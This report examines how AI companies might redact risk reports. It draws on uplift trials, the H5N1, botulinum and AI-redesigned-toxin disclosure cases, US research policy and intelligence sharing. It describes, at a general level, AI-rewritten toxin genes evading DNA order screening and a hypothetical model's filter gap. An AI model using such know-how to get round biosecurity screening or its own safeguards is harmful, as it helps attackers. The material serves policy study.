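A gap is much less useful to attackers once it has been repaired, so a redaction meant to hide one should have an end date. But Lewis and colleagues noted that a fact can become more hazardous if the technique needed to exploit it is about to get much cheaper, so a company should also ask how useful the passage will be to an attacker in a few years. This applies more to biological details than to filters, which the company will have replaced by then.

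Apart from the date of a repair, risk ratings and release decisions give an attacker little useful information, so the safety argument for hiding them from the public is weak.

For misalignment, the question is what information a future model, rather than a terrorist, would have without the publication. Published details of tests may enter that model's training data and make the tests less informative.

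### What the uplift trials can and can't settle

If people with little training could turn written instructions into a working weapon, companies would have to treat every technical detail as dangerous. The best public evidence on this comes from a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but one had AI tools blocked, while the other could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

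Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real, fully equipped laboratory, without human guidance on the science. Their tasks represented the steps needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would complete them with AI and 12% without it.

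AI may still have helped somewhat. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of its members reached the step. When they pooled the tasks, AI appeared to multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a harmful effect on performance) to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks, so it could have missed a real effect.

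A lack of practical skill seems to have limited people. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, started from the same premise, that skill rather than knowledge is often the main barrier for untrained people.

None of this measures the effect of reading a threat model. Hong and colleagues varied access to an assistant that answers questions, looks at photographs and suggests what to do next, none of which a document can do. The group without AI is arguably the closer comparison, since its members could read almost anything on the open web for eight weeks. Few of them finished, which suggests that written information alone doesn't take most novices very far. But they had no expert's account of where novices fail, and no safeguards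 to get around. Real attacks are harder than the trial, which left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, though a determined group with some experience could do better than a lone volunteer.

The result is also old by AI standards. Most of the trial used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and companies have since released several generations of much stronger models. Hong and colleagues cautioned against using their results as a worst-case estimate. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the trial's authors, calls the trial a snapshot of mid-2025 and proposes running new ones about every six months, which would have produced two more by now.

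Research on computer-based tasks supports the opposite conclusion. Zhang and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The AI models often scored higher working alone than the novices did using them. Both this study and the laboratory trial used models from 2025, so the difference in results comes mainly from the kind of task.

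In a 2026 Anthropic trial, PhD-level biologists with AI scored 0.64 on average for their plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, while those with only the internet scored 0.37, although Anthropic did not judge even the best plans fully viable. This suggests that people who can already work in a laboratory may gain more from AI than the novices in the 2025 trial did. They are also the readers who could do the most with a detailed threat model. The 2025 laboratory trial is therefore poor evidence that publication is harmless, because it tested novices using older AI models rather than specialists reading a threat model.

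### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Attackers are only some of the readers, and publication can also help people who want to protect against misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2020) argues that whether publishing research reduces misuse depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. That depends partly on whether attackers would discover the same thing independently and whether an adequate defence exists.

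Openness has its best record in software security. A researcher finds a flaw, the maker writes a patch, and users install it. Attackers may know about the flaw by then, but they can no longer exploit it on updated machines, and publicity gives slow makers and users a reason to act. Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but objected that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion without checking whether it applied to AI.

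Biology is the strongest reason to doubt that defenders will fix a published weakness before an attacker uses it. Human immune systems can't be updated overnight like software. A vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and distributed, and some people will refuse it. An attacker who learns of a new weakness in human defences might therefore have years to use it. Publishing this kind of information and hoping that defenders act first is reckless.

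A biological threat model for an AI system contains both sorts of weakness, though. Only the company can patch the gap in L4's filter, so telling the public before the repair would help attackers and do very little for defenders, except perhaps give them a way to press a company that refuses to act. Telling the company's own engineers would be much less risky and could get the gap closed. The same gap in an open-weight model, whose trained files anyone can download, would be much harder to deal with because the company can't recall the copies. The biological step that L4 makes easier stays easier to exploit even after the repair, because an attacker can take the idea to another model.

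Defenders also need information early when defences are slow to develop. If a countermeasure takes five years, a vaccine developer who hears of the threat today is much better placed than one who hears of it after an attack. In the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu experiments, supporters of publication argued that surveillance teams needed to know which mutations to look for. So although the slowness of biological defences is a good reason not to tell everyone about a threat, it is a weak reason to withhold the information from vaccine developers.

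Lewis and colleagues recommended disclosing hazardous information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones, and suggested intermediate options such as verifying who gets access. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish pointed out that, for some ideas, telling one key researcher brings almost all the benefit of sharing while avoiding most of the risk.

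## What has biology gained by withholding dual-use findings?

In December 2011, the US government tried to share the details of bird flu research with only the few people who needed them, but it dropped the idea within four months. Biologists have since tried other ways of withholding details, and the results depended heavily on whether the people who could build a defence received them.

### Bird flu in ferrets

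H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily between them, but health officials have long worried that it could evolve to spread more easily. In 2011 two laboratories funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that it had more potential to do this than scientists had believed. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each made viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka submitted his to Nature.

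The journals' editors saw that the results might help someone make a weapon, so they asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, for an opinion. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, mainly because it thought the benefits for vaccines, treatments and bird monitoring did not justify the risk of misuse.

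The board still wanted people to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), it asked the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The request wasn't binding, but CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, called it unprecedented in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). NIH said the government was working on a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need for them, such as flu surveillance teams.

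No such system was ready when the board met again in March. The reason, according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, was that no one was able and willing to decide who should get the full text, since one laboratory was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international. The board could recommend restricted circulation, but without a way to deliver the details, following its advice would have kept them from the surveillance teams as well as from terrorists.

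At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. Both groups then revised their papers. On March 29 and 30 the NSABB read the new versions, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

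NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons, which start with a disagreement about what Fouchier had made. The majority concluded that his mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so nobody could misuse the paper in the near term. The six dissenters thought the altered viruses appeared as pathogenic as the original strain, and that the paper would be immediately useful to an attacker.

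They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought new field evidence suggested that knowing the specific mutations could help officials assess circulating strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, so looking for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They also thought surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The majority worried, too, that other countries might cooperate less on flu if they thought the United States was withholding useful health information.

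Kawaoka explained the reversal more simply in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. He thought the board better understood the public health value of his work after his group explained how few mutations separated a key protein in circulating viruses from one that allowed airborne spread in ferrets. If he was right, the board had asked for redactions in December partly because it had not yet heard the best case for publishing.

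The government accepted the board's new advice in April, The Scientist reported, and both papers eventually appeared in full. The dispute led the authors to clarify their results, which improved the papers, and gave the board a closer look at the risk. But it also delayed publication and drew worldwide attention to the experiments, and it did not produce a way to share the details selectively. Both sides of the board had agreed in March that such a mechanism was a "critical need".

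The split vote also suggests how hard these judgments are. Eighteen experts had the full text, the authors in the room and secret intelligence, and still disagreed about whether the paper would help an attacker. A company that makes the same judgment about its own document in private should expect to get some of its redactions wrong.

### The Dutch export licence

The American debate surprised the Dutch government. According to slides from UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, Dutch officials saw an export licence as the only instrument they had, and they treated submitting the manuscript to a foreign journal as something like exporting sensitive technology.

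Fouchier at first planned to publish his H5N1 study without a Dutch export licence. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied for the licence under protest, and the government granted it on April 27, 2012.

Erasmus went to court over whether the government could demand an export licence for a scientific paper. A Dutch district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the appeal judges saw no case to decide, because Fouchier had applied for the licence and received it. After more than three years, the courts had not settled the question.

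Dutch officials had much stronger powers than the NSABB, which could only advise. But they used those powers to decide whether the paper could be sent to Science, which did not help the flu laboratories that needed the methods.

### A toxin that other laboratories couldn't test

In October 2013, Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported the first new type of botulinum toxin in over 40 years. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxin in case of an attack. The team found the new toxin in a sample from a baby with botulism, named it "type H" and reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it.

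This time the author, Arnon, asked to withhold the toxin's genetic sequence. The Journal of Infectious Diseases would normally have required the sequence, but it let him leave it out and planned to add it once an antitoxin existed, according to Scientific American. This plan looked better than the one for H5N1 because it withheld one specific item, told readers why, and specified the event that would end the secrecy.

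But that event depended on other laboratories obtaining the material. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) shows from internal emails how long they waited. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, first asked Arnon for the bacterial strain in 2011. In May 2012 officials from several agencies met him, and all wanted the strain to check whether the stockpiled antitoxin worked. That September an NIH official wrote to Arnon, saying he was ready to "declare defeat" over what might be a serious vulnerability. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

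The federal officials had not recommended withholding the sequence, although California's health department had told the media they had. The department corrected its statement in April 2014 after inquiries from NPR. The journal's editors said they had expected Arnon to share the strain and the data with reputable scientists.

Other specialists had no more success than the CDC. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for at least part of the sequence, which he said would have improved diagnostic tests around the world. Arnon suggested that he search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, pointed out that nobody without access to the material could tell whether this toxin was really a new type.

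Johnson's doubts were justified. By December 2014 CDC scientists had found that the stockpiled antitoxin protected mice, according to GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014). The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence that month. The full study by the CDC and the University of Wisconsin followed in June 2015. Its first author, Susan Maslanka, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, which may have been weaker, though she called this a guess.

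The toxin could still do harm, however. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2019) reported that neutralising it took about 500 times as much of the stockpiled antitoxin as neutralising an ordinary type A toxin, so a single vial might not be enough for some patients. Arnon co-wrote the paper, so he was not a neutral judge of how worried people should have been, but the calculation rests on published measurements. It also makes the delay look worse, because the people who manage the stockpile would have wanted to know in 2011 that they might need extra vials.

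### What the secrecy cost

Nobody can count the attacks that withholding the sequence prevented, if there were any. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would let someone make a dangerous new weapon. One of the journal's reviewers disagreed and thought the risk of misuse outweighed the benefit of immediate release. But the reviewer also thought the paper had little value for medicine or biodefence without the sequence, and suggested publishing everything after a year or two.

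The harms are easier to list than the gains. For more than two years the CDC couldn't check whether its antitoxin worked against the new toxin. Laboratories elsewhere had no test that could identify a patient poisoned by it. Scientists who doubted the original claim couldn't check it, and others eventually had to work out the sequence again.

Most of these problems came from keeping the material from specialists, which was a separate decision from keeping the sequence out of the journal. Arnon could have sent the strain to the CDC in 2011 and still published the redacted paper in 2013. He withheld the sequence on the grounds that no antitoxin worked, but the laboratories that could have disproved this had no strain to test.

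Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, praised Arnon's team for noticing the danger and the journal for publishing a warning without the sequence. But he thought the team should have sent the strain to other laboratories sooner, perhaps before publication, and could have shared the sequence with them under confidentiality agreements. To stop scientists from using security as an excuse to hold back competitors, he suggested having a third party without a conflict of interest keep such data, or requiring their release by a fixed date.

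### Redesigned toxins and a neutral archive

Ten years later, a group led from Microsoft built something close to Keim's third party after finding a weakness in the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA for laboratories check each order against known dangerous sequences and hold back suspicious orders. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the protein designer David Baker, used AI to rewrite the sequence of ricin, a plant poison, so that it looked different but the protein might still be toxic. They sent the new sequences to four DNA companies in 2023, and virtually all passed the screening, The Tech (2025) reported.

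They presented the problem at a workshop that October. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, told them they probably didn't want to distribute their paper. Horvitz says in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that they instead followed the cybersecurity practice of keeping a newly found flaw secret until there is a patch, and worked privately for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to test and improve the screening software. *Science* published the paper in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the patches.

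This is the clearest gain from secrecy among the three cases. The defenders knew about the flaw from the start and could fix it with software, and the group published once they had. This gain would be much harder to repeat with a finding like Fouchier's, which has no quick fix.

The group still had to decide what to print. Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts gave it conflicting advice, with some urging full openness so that others could build on the work. It settled on tiered access. The article is public, while the sensitive data and code are with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. The scheme works like this:

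- Any researcher can apply to IBBIS, giving their identity, their affiliation and what they want the material for.
- A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
- The material comes in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.
- Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to what they will receive, including a promise not to disclose it.
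- IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft's group provided an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely.

Science accepted the arrangement, and Horvitz believes it was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard. The scheme has a decision-maker, which the H5N1 plan lacked, and the authors don't choose their own readers. The scheme isn't fully independent of the authors, though, because they funded it and an IBBIS employee has co-authored their work.

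Horvitz's account omits how many people have applied, how many the committee has turned down and how long a decision takes. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell whether the archive is in regular use or effectively closed. IBBIS could publish them each year without revealing anything about toxins.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) used the archive again in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* to test whether a buyer could get past the patched software by ordering a redesigned gene in pieces. They cut 5,505 redesigned sequences into about 700,000 fragments and ran them through four screening tools. Two reliably caught fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. All four became less reliable as the fragments grew less similar to natural sequences.

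The article's choices about what to publish and what to withhold are a good model for a redacted risk report. Readers learn that the screening has a weak point, roughly where it is and how much it matters. The article calls the companies Provider 1 to Provider 4, so an attacker doesn't learn where to place an order, and the list of which fragments each tool caught is available only through IBBIS. Someone asking how well screening works in general doesn't need the withheld details, though a DNA company choosing between the tools would need the names.

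Publishing the weak point seemed fairly safe because design software could not yet exploit it well. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) reported laboratory tests with harmless proteins, in which the tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and escaped screening. This result will become less reassuring as the tools improve. The 2026 study also can't show that strangers get access to the archive, because it was written largely by people from Microsoft, IBBIS and organisations that make or use screening software.

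### Grading data before anyone writes the paper

In all three cases, people had to improvise after the discovery. Two 2026 proposals would sort sensitive biological material into risk levels in advance.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, focus on data that could train an AI model to design or improve a virus. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

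| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern | The vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Genome sequences of those viruses |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Measurements of which animal tissues a virus can bind to |
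| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Transmission rates for different variants |
| BDL-4 | How a potential pandemic virus could become worse than its known natural forms | Sequences labelled with changes that increase transmission |

New results like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's would presumably go in the top level. BDL-0 data would stay completely open, and controls would get stricter at higher levels. They might include logs of who used the data, limits on downloads and, for the most sensitive material, secure computer systems where researchers can analyze the data but not remove it. Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the rules only to newly created data and lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing does the most good.

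Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. Developers of two biological AI models left out certain viral data, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When researchers later trained one of the models on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. This supports controlling the data, but it also shows that someone who has the data can easily undo a developer's precaution.

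The scheme's weak point is its assumption that data on a mutation's effects are more dangerous than the sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If these models keep improving, much of the material in the lower levels will be classified too low.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, applies similar thinking to AI tools. It sets four levels of risk, and the checks on a user depend on both the tool's level and the kind of access the user wants (Rogue Scholar, 2026). Considering access separately is sensible, because someone who only needs to run a tool on a company's server poses less risk than someone who wants to download it.

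Either scheme would make it harder to redact for convenience, because an author who wanted to withhold something would have to cite a category that others had defined before the result existed.

### US policy since 2012

The NSABB's main lesson from H5N1 was that officials should look for dual-use problems early in a project, because it is too late by the time a manuscript is ready. The day before the board reversed itself, the government began requiring federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. It added more rules in 2014 and 2017, then combined them in a 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens.

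In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous and told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy. It also called for a strategy on research done without federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* pointed out that earlier policies had not covered such research.

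The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that could have serious consequences for society and that, for example, makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from using a limited list of pathogens to judging what the research could lead to.

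A new independent body must review projects that might cross the line, and should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Its reviewers must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, without sensitive details. It can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared their work raised no concern. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

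The policy covers publication in much less detail. A researcher's safety plan can include warning a journal before submitting a manuscript, and authors must describe their precautions if the journal asks. Journals "should consider" setting up their own review procedures. The government has therefore put most of its effort into preventing researchers from producing dangerous results, and has largely left editors to decide how to handle any that are produced.

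Some infectious disease experts think the restrictions go too far and could weaken preparation for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The minority on the NSABB wanted to withhold Fouchier's data, but a ban on the experiment would have left everyone, including defenders, without the data.

Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until that guidance and the review body are in place. Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. However, a White House office will set up a group to monitor advances in AI and biology. A study like the one on redesigned toxins could go ahead, and the scientists and their journal would still largely decide whether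 to keep its details confidential.

### Who decides on the cuts

Other people have a say in what a biologist publishes. A funder can attach conditions to a grant, an editor can demand changes, and a government can ask a board for advice. Fouchier wanted to publish his results and the NSABB wanted cuts, so each side had to give reasons that the other could challenge. When an AI company publishes a risk report, it writes the text, decides which parts are dangerous and removes them itself.

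AI companies also have different incentives from biologists, who build careers on publishing and so need people who can tell them to hold something back. A company has commercial and legal reasons to say less about its failures, so it needs someone who can tell it to restore passages it has removed. A board like the NSABB would be a poor fit for this if it reviewed only what the company proposed to publish, because it would never see those passages.

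The botulinum case is the closest match. Arnon seems to have been sincere, but he judged his own finding too dangerous to share and also controlled the material that could have proved him wrong. If the company behind the invented L4 model said that its filter had a gap too dangerous to describe, outsiders would be in the same position as Johnson, who could see that the evidence was incomplete but couldn't test the claim.

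Outsiders would also find it harder to get around an AI company's secrecy. Once another laboratory had the botulinum strain, it could work out the withheld sequence for itself. Outsiders can't rebuild an AI company's internal systems or examine its contractor traffic, so they depend on the company for evidence even when they know what to ask for.

A funder's main threat, the loss of grants, would also have little effect on most AI companies, since few depend on federal life sciences funding. Biology's reviews are slow by AI standards. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so a 90-day review would take up at least half of that interval. An archive like the one at IBBIS suits data that will be sensitive for years, but a company might repair a gap in its filters before a committee decided who could read about it.

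## What has classified intelligence sharing shown about restricted circulation?

US intelligence agencies have spent decades trying to get sensitive details to the people who need them and no one else, the same problem that made the H5N1 plan fail. Despite detailed rules and a large staff, they have made serious mistakes in both directions. Before the September 11, 2001 attacks, they withheld information from people who could have used it. Since then, three people with far more access than their jobs required have leaked secrets on a large scale.

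### How the system works

The US government classifies information at three levels, according to the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to do: damage to national security (Confidential), serious damage (Secret) and exceptionally grave damage (Top Secret). These definitions appear in the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the government.

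To read classified information, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after checking their background and judging them trustworthy. They must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the information. Need to know restricts circulation even among people with clearances, so a Top Secret clearance gives no general right to read Top Secret documents.

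Compartments narrow the readership further. Each is a closed group formed around one source, method or programme, and people outside it can't see the material whatever their clearance. The wartime factories at Oak Ridge restricted information in a similar way, and most people there didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb.

Under originator control, the agency that wrote a report decides whether its recipients can pass it on. That agency usually knows best which details would expose a source. But it may not know who else could use the report, and it rarely suffers if they don't get it.

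Tear-lines are meant to ease this problem. A tear-line is a part of a report that gives the substance without the sensitive sources and methods, so that more people can read it. Suppose a secret report describes an intercepted call in which two named men discuss attacking a port next week. The port's police need to know about the port and the date, but not the names or the call.

The rules are in ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US agencies:

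- A tear-line must be consistent with the original report, and its author must write it for the broadest possible readership.
- Most threat reports under originator control must come with one.
- Anyone who needs a tear-line that doesn't exist can request it and suggest the wording. The agency generally has seven days to respond, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent.
- An agency that refuses must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the head of that agency. The agency heads can take unresolved disputes to the Director of National Intelligence.
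- Raw reports of threats to specific people, places or targets in the United States must have an unclassified tear-line that rates the source's credibility, even if the rating is only "undetermined".

These rules go further than any AI company's published framework because they set a deadline for the people who hold the information. ODNI's *ICD 710*, a directive on marking documents, also tells authors to decide separately whether to classify something and whether to limit its distribution, and to use the least restrictive controls that apply.

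### What didn't get through in 2001

The 9/11 Commission identified several missed chances to find Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, two of the hijackers. The CIA had tracked Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. It knew that he had a US visa and, by March, that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles.

In January 2001, an informant shared by the CIA and the FBI recognised Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the USS Cole, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. This linked Mihdhar, a future September 11 hijacker, to a known terrorist. The FBI's main investigators on the Cole case didn't learn of the identification until after September 11. Their agent on the scene received the reports that the CIA sent to other agencies, but the identification appeared only in internal CIA reports that he couldn't see. He and the CIA officer involved were friends, and the 9/11 Commission cited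 the episode as an example of how gaps in information sharing can occur even when both sides mean well.

On June 11 analysts from both agencies met FBI agents in New York. An FBI analyst, whom the Commission calls "Jane", showed the agents photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and they asked why the pictures had been taken. Jane had reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents would have recognised from an earlier case. She didn't tell them because the reports were marked not to be shared with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, but nobody asked him about them. He later said he wasn't authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Mihdhar got a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on July 4.

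When the FBI finally began looking for Mihdhar in late August, an experienced agent on the Cole case asked to join the search. Jane told him that he couldn't because of "the wall", a set of rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations. He replied that "someday someone will die". The Commission found that Jane had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have searched for Mihdhar as part of the Cole case, and the agency that produced the reports had already approved sharing them with him. The FBI instead gave the search to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He had 30 days, and was still working on it on September 11.

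John Ashcroft, then attorney general, blamed the failures on Justice Department memos from 1995. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2009), the Commission's staff called this an erroneous oversimplification in a study. The study, which was about the failure to share information, stayed classified for five years.

Jane's mistake was understandable, because someone unsure what the rules allow will usually withhold the document. The 9/11 Commission pointed out that officials could face criminal, civil or workplace penalties for sharing too much, but none for sharing too little. It also objected that the need-to-know rule assumes "it is possible to know, in advance, who will need to use the information". The CIA, for example, could hardly have guessed which FBI agent would recognise a building in the Middle East.

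But sharing more wouldn't have been enough. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters about the number of suspicious people at flight schools, but the managers he addressed didn't see the memo until after the attacks. In August the FBI began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, who had little flying experience and wanted to learn to handle a 747. The immigration service arrested him for overstaying his visa. CIA director George Tenet received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly" but didn't discuss it with the White House or the FBI, because he saw it as an FBI case.

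In the Moussaoui case, FBI headquarters also sent the aviation regulator and other agencies a summary that left out an important detail, the case agent's belief that Moussaoui planned to hijack a plane. Headquarters would not let the Minneapolis office send the regulator its fuller report, so a supervisor sent the agent to explain in person. The regulator seems to have done nothing even then.

The Commission thought that even with better sharing, investigators would have needed luck as well as skill to find Mihdhar and Hazmi in time, though detaining them might have derailed the plot. It also had the benefit of hindsight. In the summer of 2001, these clues were mixed in with many other threat reports, most of which pointed overseas.

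The Commission's main remedy was to have whoever writes a report separate the facts from the sources and methods in the first draft. As many people as possible would get the facts, anyone could ask for more, and the system would log each request. Readers who had seen the facts would at least know there was something to ask about, which the agents in New York did not know.

### How much of the secrecy is unnecessary

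Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, compiled officials' estimates of over-classification for Congress in *Rising Tide of Secrecy* (2005). The estimates ranged from about 50% to 90%. The highest came from Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of Ronald Reagan's National Security Council, who thought that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets.

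These numbers are much less precise than they look. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, is listed as saying that three-quarters of the classified material he read shouldn't have been secret. Government Executive's *Agencies criticized for overclassifying information* (2004) reports that he put the share at half only days later. A Pentagon official estimated "50-50" after first telling a congressman that she didn't know. Still, these people had handled the secrets themselves, and several ran parts of the system, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

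In the 2024 fiscal year, a panel of senior officials ruled on appeals over 33 documents that agencies had refused to declassify. It released 20 in full and six in part, and upheld the agencies on seven, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. These results show that agencies often defend secrecy that other officials, with full access to the text, consider unnecessary. They don't show how many documents agencies classify wrongly in the first place, because people presumably appeal when they expect to win, and old secrets become less sensitive.

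Appeals to declassify US government documents can take a very long time. In one year, the panel that hears them decided 14 and closed another 44 without a ruling, while 34 new ones arrived. About 1,200 were waiting, and clearing that backlog at the same pace would take roughly 50 years. One set of papers the panel released that year concerned US involvement in Laos in 1961. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) attributes more than half of the backlog to agencies that missed their own deadlines. Under new procedures from August 2026, the panel can vote to send those cases back to the agencies and track whether they decide them.

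The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) says that 17 interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of presidential briefings from the 9/11 Commission's own records are still classified, even though the Commission said it wanted them released.

Unnecessary secrecy can put people in danger. Christopher Shays, then a Republican congressman, recalled in 2004 that a Pentagon inspector general had found leaks in about 40% of the military's chemical masks. The Army disputed the finding for six years while the study stayed classified. Shays knew about it but couldn't warn the soldiers who wore the masks. An enemy might have learned something from the study, which is the usual argument for hiding a gap in a safeguard, but the secrecy also kept the people relying on the masks from demanding better ones.

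### Three large leaks

After 2001, agencies opened more of their files to one another, and the State Department put many of its diplomatic cables on a military network for material classified up to Secret. Estimates of how many people could use that network ranged from about half a million to three million. One of them, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks about 250,000 cables and nearly half a million military reports in 2010. She was able to copy the files onto a rewritable disc. Her job of assessing threats to her brigade required reports on Iraq, but not confidential messages from embassies around the world.

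After Manning's leak, the State Department took its cables off the network, the Pentagon restricted the use of discs and portable drives, and in 2011 President Obama ordered a government-wide programme against insider threats. The leak did damage, but it was hard to measure. At Manning's sentencing, the general who had led the Pentagon's review said he knew of no one killed because the files named them.

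Edward Snowden worked for contractors at the National Security Agency (NSA). He had been a systems administrator, which gave him access to files he had no need to read. A House committee later estimated that he took 1.5 million documents, though journalists published only a small fraction from 2013 onwards. After the leaks, the NSA announced that it would cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by 90% and require two people to work together on the most sensitive tasks. A Pentagon inspector general found in 2016 that the NSA had not fully carried out some of its planned reforms.

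Snowden's leak also exposed a weakness of restricted oversight. The NSA had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years, with the approval of a secret court and the knowledge of the congressional intelligence committees. Senator Ron Wyden objected to the government's interpretation of the law but could only hint at it in public. After the programme became public, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law didn't authorise it, and Congress ended it.

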